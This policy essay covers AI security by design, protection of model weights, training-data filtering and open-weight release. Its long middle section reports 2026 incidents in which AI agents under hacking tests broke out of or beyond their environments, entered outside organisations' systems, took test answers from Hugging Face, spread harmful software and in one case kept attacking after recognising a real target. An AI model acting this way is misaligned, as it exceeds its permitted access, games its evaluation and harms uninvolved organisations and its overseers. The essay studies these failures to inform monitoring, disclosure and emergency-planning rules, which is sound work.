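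Word leaked before the fixes were ready. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that many people feared attackers with AI would move faster than the websites' owners, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reports that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks.

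A fix protects only the sites that install it. If 10 million sites needed one and half of those still unprotected installed it each day, more than 300,000 would still be vulnerable after five days. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can study it to find the flaw. AI probably speeds up finding, fixing and exploiting flaws, but it cannot make the owner of a neglected site install the fix.

The Cyber Resilience Act would have helped only a little, even if all of it had applied. A website is not usually a product under the Act, and PHP is free, open-source software. A company that sells a product containing PHP must deal with flaws in PHP. An organisation that supports an open-source project may have lighter duties, such as having a security policy, but cannot be fined under the Act. Products sold before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the security requirements unless their makers later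 modify them substantially.

Security by design therefore works slowly, as companies write new code and replace or verify the old. PHP, for example, dates from 1995, and its core is still largely written in C. Until such code is gone, people also need ways to detect attacks, shut systems down and restore them. The websites that limited access in October 2026 used such preparation to gain time for a fix.

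### Trained behaviour

An AI model is harder to secure by design than a website. Programmers write the code that trains and runs a model, and they can verify that code or write it in a safe language. But the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training adjusts, so no engineer can find and delete a line that makes it help with malware. Engineers also have no precise statement of safe behaviour to prove, because whether a response breaks a rule like "Never help anyone cause serious harm" depends on what the user intends and already knows.

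Designers can still limit what a model can do in a particular product. If an email assistant has no access to a company's bank account, no message can trick it into making a payment, whatever the model's flaws. An engineer can check that limit in ordinary software. Limiting access works less well when the danger is the information a model gives, since giving answers is its purpose.

In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2023), Ee, O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers move safety work to earlier stages of development, for example by choosing training data carefully. They caution that this approach can miss issues that span several stages and covers little of what other people do with a model, so they would combine it with defence in depth.

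A 1961 accident illustrates the need for layers of protection. An American bomber broke up over North Carolina and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. The accident disabled three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, and only the fourth, a switch, prevented an explosion. The bomb's designers had built in safety from the start, but a common-cause failure almost defeated it.

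### Protecting the weights

The most direct use of security by design for an AI model is to stop people from stealing it. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and change how it behaves. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels by the strongest attackers that each could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Rough scale of the operation |
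|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person with basic skills, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking units in routine operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

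Like a nuclear plant's design basis threat, a security level specifies the attacker instead of the chance of an attack. Testers can act as a level 3 attacker without knowing how many criminal syndicates want a model's weights. The developer still has to judge who might try to steal them in order to choose a level. RAND's researchers thought in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. If they were right, no achievable level would have been adequate for a model worth a top-priority operation.

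Some protections, such as limits on outgoing data, work against many kinds of thief, including criminals, spies and dishonest employees. If a model's weights take up a terabyte and the network around them can send out only one megabit a second, any of them would need about 93 days to copy the weights over that network, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic included limits on outgoing data among the protections it introduced in May 2025.

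Securing a model's weights does not stop a customer from misusing the model through its normal interface, and it is irrelevant once the developer publishes them.

### Leaving dangerous material out

Developers that plan to publish a model can try to make it less dangerous by filtering its training data. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

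The filter doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, and the filtered model was still far more capable at hacking than anything Moonshot had offered before. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, so a company that wants a good programming model can probably remove only part of its hacking ability.

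Filtering training data may work better where the danger depends on specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without worsening their results on unrelated tests. The knowledge was also harder to restore later than in models with other safeguards. The researchers still recommended additional safeguards, because filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information obtained elsewhere. Their models were also much smaller than those at the frontier, and a more capable model might infer some of the missing facts.

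In both cases the developer had to identify the danger before training, so filtering offers little protection against a hazard that nobody has anticipated. Filtering can also hinder defenders. The researchers who found PHP's flaws used AI models, and a model that knows less about attacks may be worse at finding weaknesses to fix.

Filtering can also change a model's risk tier, depending on where the regulator sets the capability threshold. It would have moved the model into the lower tier at a threshold of 85% on Moonshot's test, but not at 80%. With or without the filter, the model would have been well over twice as successful on the test as its predecessor.

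### Why nobody can recall released weights

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026 as files that anyone can download, copy and run on their own computers. The company can delete its own copy and ask websites to do the same, but it cannot find every other copy or force people to erase theirs. It also cannot see how people use the model or block someone who abuses it.

The Cyber Resilience Act, like most product law, relies on manufacturers being able to repair or recall what they have sold. This works reasonably well for PHP because website owners want fixes that protect their sites. Someone who wants to misuse an AI model has a reason to refuse a new version with better safeguards, because the safeguards would protect other people from that misuse. That user can keep the old version.

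Published weights let researchers study a model closely and hospitals use it without sending patients' records to another company. Customers also keep the model if the developer closes or raises its prices. For most models these benefits may well outweigh the danger. But if testers discover a dangerous ability six months after release, the developer can restrict the model that day only if it kept the weights private.

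A regulator can move a private model to a stricter tier as evidence comes in. With published weights, the tier has to be right on the day of release and allow for tools and methods that people will invent later, so the safety margin should be wider than for a private model. A developer could also offer the model through its own service for several months first, to learn from actual misuse while it can still decide not to publish the weights.

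## AI agents that escaped testing in 2026, and plans for AI emergencies

A developer that keeps a model private can restrict the model as soon as it discovers a danger, but discovering the danger may take months. In 2026 at least four companies disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Two of the companies appear to have taken two to three months to find out.

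The companies were measuring how well their models could hack. In a typical test, the model had to break into a made-up company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards, because they could learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refused to hack.

| Developer | When it happened | Whose systems the agents entered | When the public learned |
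|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | By mid-July | Hugging Face, plus accounts on four other services | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (whose agents) |
| Anthropic | From April | Three organisations | 30 July |
| Meta | By early August | One unnamed organisation | 5 August |
| Google | May | Three companies | 18 September |

### What the agents did

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, noticed the first of these attacks itself. The software developer Simon Willison notes that when the company reported the attack on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, were responsible. The models had broken out of an isolated test environment and taken the answers to their test from Hugging Face's database. OpenAI's security team had also spotted the unusual activity.

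Hugging Face found that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but it found no tampering with its public models, according to Paubox's *OpenAI says its AI agent drove Hugging Face breach*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) keeps a public record of AI incidents and hazards. An AI-generated entry in that record, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), adds that nobody stole customer data.

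The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found that six had involved real break-ins, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems in the hour or so before the hosting site's automatic security removed it. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

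"Escape" describes only the OpenAI case well. Anthropic's models were working in an environment that Irregular, an outside testing company, ran and that had been left connected to the internet by mistake. The models had been told there was no connection, so at first they mistook real companies for part of the exercise. Meta and Google also blamed tests run by Irregular. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular denied any "sandbox escape".

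Engineers can close an open connection much more easily than they can contain a model that can find new ways out, so the difference matters more to them than to the companies whose systems the agents entered.

Two other cases are less clear. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online after testers deliberately gave it internet access. *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), another AI-generated summary in the OECD's record, also lists the Chinese company Moonshot.

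In July Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. Even so, one older model had continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while the newest had stopped. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed the models' recklessness and their tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that both companies later disclosed more misbehaviour than they had at first.

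### Why nobody noticed sooner

Three developers had trouble with the same testing company, the kind of common-cause failure that nuclear engineers worry about. An assessor who treated each developer's tests as an independent risk would have underestimated the chance of several incidents in one season.

The break-ins were also rare enough to miss. Anthropic had generally run automated checks on only a sample of test transcripts afterwards. If it had checked a random 10% of the 141,006 runs, the sample would have had a 47% chance of including at least one of the six runs involved in the break-ins. The chance of including a run from all three incidents would have been about 0.3%, because two of them involved only one run each.

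Google's case shows how a company's choice of words can delay disclosure. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that it told all the relevant developers in late July. Google confirmed the incidents about seven weeks later, after the Wall Street Journal approached it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google's reason was that it saw a case of "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment, and that the model had stopped each time.

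Anyone whose systems an AI agent has entered needs to change passwords and check for damage, whatever the agent believed at the time. A disclosure rule should therefore depend on what happened to outsiders, which investigators can establish, rather than on why the model acted. Google may be right about what the model believed, and it did contact the affected companies.

### Duties before release

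Most tiered duties for AI begin when a company releases a model, but these incidents happened during testing. The EU AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Code of Practice applies earlier, calling for light evaluations at set points throughout a model's life, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). China requires providers of many public-facing AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before the public uses them, so these duties are also tied to release.

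California's SB 53 requires developers to summarise the risks from using their AI models internally. This partly fills a gap that experts complained about in December 2025, when they noted that dangerous behaviour often first appears inside the company. But the summaries concern only catastrophic risks, so a developer could comply without mentioning the chance that an AI agent would break into a small firm's systems during a test.

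The companies' own capability thresholds have a different problem, which is that a company must test a model before it can decide which safeguards the model requires. Here the test itself was the dangerous activity, so a tier based on its results would come too late to protect anyone from the test.

The companies had in effect put these tests in a low risk tier. Anthropic acknowledges that a test with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk". In the spring it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But nobody had ranked evaluations as a high risk, and the effort missed them, especially those run by outside companies.

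Fixed rules would have worked better than a more careful ranking of risk. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that an environment is isolated before every evaluation, state clearly what is off-limits, and monitor each run as it happens. Testers can follow these rules without knowing how capable the model is. The rules would have helped less with OpenAI's prototype, which broke out of an environment that really was isolated, although live monitoring might have caught it sooner.

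The rules delay work. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and held back some higher-risk training for several weeks. In a 2026 letter, Senator Blunt Rochester's office also asked Meta how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. If a named person has to sign for that decision, that person has a reason to check whether the connection is closed.

### Who must report, and how fast

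Several laws require AI companies to report serious incidents to the authorities:

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline after learning of the incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of rights, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents |
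| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 |

The duty on high-risk systems would not have covered a hacking test, because that is not a listed use, and the duty will have no practical effect until December 2027.

The Code's five-day category fits better, because an AI agent that breaks into a company's database has plainly caused a cybersecurity breach. It is debatable whether the breach was "serious" and whether the duty covers a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The EU's AI Office also could not enforce these duties until 2 August, after OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed the incidents publicly.

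SB 53 probably did not cover most of the incidents. It requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Two involve death or injury, one from stolen model weights and the other from loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the 2026 break-ins fell far short of. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it.

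Only OpenAI's case comes close to the fourth kind. California could argue that the test was meant to measure hacking, not escape, and that a model able to break out of isolation is more dangerous than anyone had assumed. OpenAI could reply that its models exploited a software flaw and deceived nobody. California sued under older statutes in November, which suggests that it did not want to rely on this argument.

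A strict deadline would not have prevented the longest delays, because each deadline runs from when the company learns of the incident. Anthropic learned in late July of break-ins that went back to April. If a company never checks its transcripts, the deadline never starts to run, so rules that require reporting also need to require monitoring.

Experts disagree about how severe the penalties for failing to report AI incidents should be. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed discussion among 36 experts at the Athens Roundtable, a policy conference held in London in December 2025. They worried that punishment discourages disclosure, that compulsory reporting becomes a formality, and that voluntary systems miss serious harm. One proposal was to require reports of severe incidents and keep reports of near misses voluntary.

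Google said nothing for seven weeks, which is evidence against making too much reporting voluntary. Companies should have to report a break-in at an outside organisation even if the damage is small, because investigators can learn from it what a more capable model might do. Lighter penalties for companies that report quickly would partly address the worry about punishment.

### What an emergency plan contains

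A report tells the authorities that something has happened. An emergency plan settles in advance what people do next, and so it needs warning signs, levels of severity and a named person who decides at each level. An invented plan might look like this:

| Level | What people observe | Who decides | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent tries to leave its test | The engineer on duty | Stop that run |
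| 2 | An agent enters another organisation's system | The company's head of security | Stop similar tests and tell the victim within a day |
| 3 | An agent is spreading, or an essential service fails | A named national official | Suspend the model and warn other countries |
| 4 | Several essential services fail, or nobody can stop the agent | The head of government | Use emergency powers |

These levels are a kind of tier, but officials assign them based on what they can see instead of estimating what might happen. All the break-ins in the first table would be level 2. But officials can respond only to what somebody has noticed, so Anthropic's first incident would have had no level for about three months.

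The response also has to match the strength of the evidence. Suppose a monitor catches every real break-in but wrongly flags one run in 10,000. Over 141,006 runs, it would raise about 14 false alarms along with the six real ones. Stopping those 20 runs would cause almost no disruption, but 14 needless suspensions of a service that millions of people use would soon lead someone to switch the monitor off.

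Companies can already suspend their own services. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after a problem with the images. Zhang and colleagues add that firms that rent out computing power could cut off the hardware an agent needs to spread. Suspending a model at level 3 would be harder, because hospitals and banks may depend on it. The plan should list these users and how they would manage without the model. Otherwise, the official may hesitate to suspend it, with good reason.

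Emergency plans also need contacts, including contacts abroad. Anthropic told Irregular and two of the three victims on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, but was still trying to reach the third when it published its account. A company in one country could also build an agent that runs on computers in a second and attacks a hospital in a third. Officials will lose hours if they have to start looking for one another's phone numbers during the attack.

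Only an exercise can show whether these plans work in the time available. If an agent reaches 15 new systems an hour and officials need two days to find out who may suspend it, it will reach 720 systems before anyone acts. Rehearsing the decision might cut the delay to two hours and the number of systems to 30. This calculation does not require an estimate of how likely the attack is.

### RAND, China and the Paris Call

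A year before the break-ins, RAND published proposals for responding when people fail to restrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*). The researchers found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response and no consensus on the best warning signs.

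Plans for AI emergencies call for governments and developers to agree on a definition of an emergency and criteria for detecting one, and for developers to write and practise escalation procedures. They also recommend tracking computing resources, protecting whistleblowers and preparing containment measures that people can use quickly. They caution that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. This is a reason to set the first warning level low enough that an attempt to escape a test triggers it, even if no attack has succeeded.

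China has gone further in including AI in its official emergency system. Its national emergency plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as threats to monitor and prevent. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for generative AI services that set out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the same four phases that China uses for other disasters: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

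Listing a hazard does not guarantee that the work to prepare for it gets done, as Britain found with pandemic influenza. The Chinese guidelines are not binding, and China's rules have mostly concerned content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues consider preparedness for AI catastrophes underdeveloped and would build capability thresholds into the first two phases. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, which they think deserve more attention than fire escapes.

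China has had some practice restricting an AI agent. After companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in early 2026, central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of concerns about data security. Getting every private user of a freely downloadable program to stop would be much harder than giving such an order to bodies the government controls.

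Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

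Shared alerts could have helped in the summer, when one company's discovery prompted another to search its records. But the United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, two of the four companies with confirmed break-ins. The promise also had no deadline, so it would have allowed Google's seven-week delay.

RAND's proposals are the most detailed about detecting and containing a model that nobody controls. China has the clearest severity levels and an existing emergency system to attach them to. The Paris Call is the only one of the three that several governments and companies have agreed to, but its commitments are the least demanding.

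### How ready anyone is

Experts at the Athens Roundtable criticised existing plans for AI incidents, and one heading in the summary of their discussion reads "Response capacity exists on paper only". Many organisations have a plan, but staff may never have practised it, or may have trained so long ago that they have forgotten it or the models have changed. Aviation and nuclear power, by contrast, require regular exercises.

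They also wrote that regulators, who can give orders, often lack the expertise to know which orders to give. The government AI safety institutes that understand the models have no such power, and they rely on companies' goodwill for early access. In an emergency, officials would have to resolve this mismatch while an agent was still running.

The discussion was not a survey or an audit, and its summary does not represent a consensus. The 2026 incidents are a better test, and the results were mixed. Hugging Face detected the attack and had begun to contain it before OpenAI got in touch. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and identified all three incidents by the next day. Both companies responded quickly once they knew, but detection was much worse, since neither Anthropic nor the victims it reached had noticed anything.

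Governments mostly acted after the incidents. Members of Congress demanded answers, and Alabama opened an investigation, according to OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). Nobody had to decide under pressure whether to suspend a model, so the incidents are little evidence of whether any government could. The agents were also pursuing a narrow goal, the answer to a test. An agent that was trying to stay hidden, or was directed by a criminal, would have been harder to stop.

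### Resilience and its limits

A guide published in 2026 with support from Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, advises governments to focus less on predicting such events. The OECD blog post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* describes the guide's approach as strengthening society's resilience by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads, and keeping the ability to adapt as governments learn more.

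The summer's incidents offer some support for each part. Anthropic's models got into real systems with basic techniques, so ordinary good security would probably have kept them out, as it would a human attacker of the same skill. The harmful software stopped spreading after an hour because the hosting site removed it automatically, without identifying it as AI-written. Anthropic and OpenAI could change their tests within days because the models were still under their control.

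Reducing vulnerability has limits against the most capable models. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws, for which even a well-run company has no fix ready. Detecting the intrusion protected Hugging Face more than its barriers to entry did.

A more basic objection is that some harms cannot be reversed. Suppose a good response would halve the cost of ten $100 million incidents a year, saving $500 million. It would not reduce the damage from an attack that cost $100 billion before anyone could react. Halving a 1% annual chance of that attack would also save $500 million on average. The choice between spending more on response and spending more on prevention then depends on whether the 1% estimate is right, and resilience was meant to avoid relying on such estimates.

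The objection applies mainly to limiting and repairing harm, and much less to fixing weaknesses beforehand. The Athens experts had a similar disagreement. Some wanted companies to anticipate plausible incidents before release, because harm could spread too quickly to undo. Others thought such requirements were burdensome and speculative, and expected opponents to call them overreach. The burden of writing down plausible incidents seems small for a model that could help kill thousands of people.

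Planning to cope with emergencies may also weaken prevention, as it did in Britain's influenza strategy. Suppose ten incidents a year cost $100 million each, and better emergency services cut the cost of each to $60 million. The annual total falls from $1 billion to $600 million. But if companies then take more risks because they expect others to deal with the damage, and the number of incidents rises to 17, the total will be $1.02 billion, slightly more than it was originally.

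In 2026 the mistake was the opposite, with confidence in prevention weakening the response. Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the set-up of the test environment, and had too little monitoring behind it. A rule could guard against both errors by requiring a working response as well as safeguards before release. The Athens summary makes a similar recommendation, that before releasing a high-risk system, major developers should have to demonstrate that they can respond to an incident. A regulator could ask for a timed exercise in which the company has to find a planted break-in among thousands of test runs, stop the model and contact the victim.
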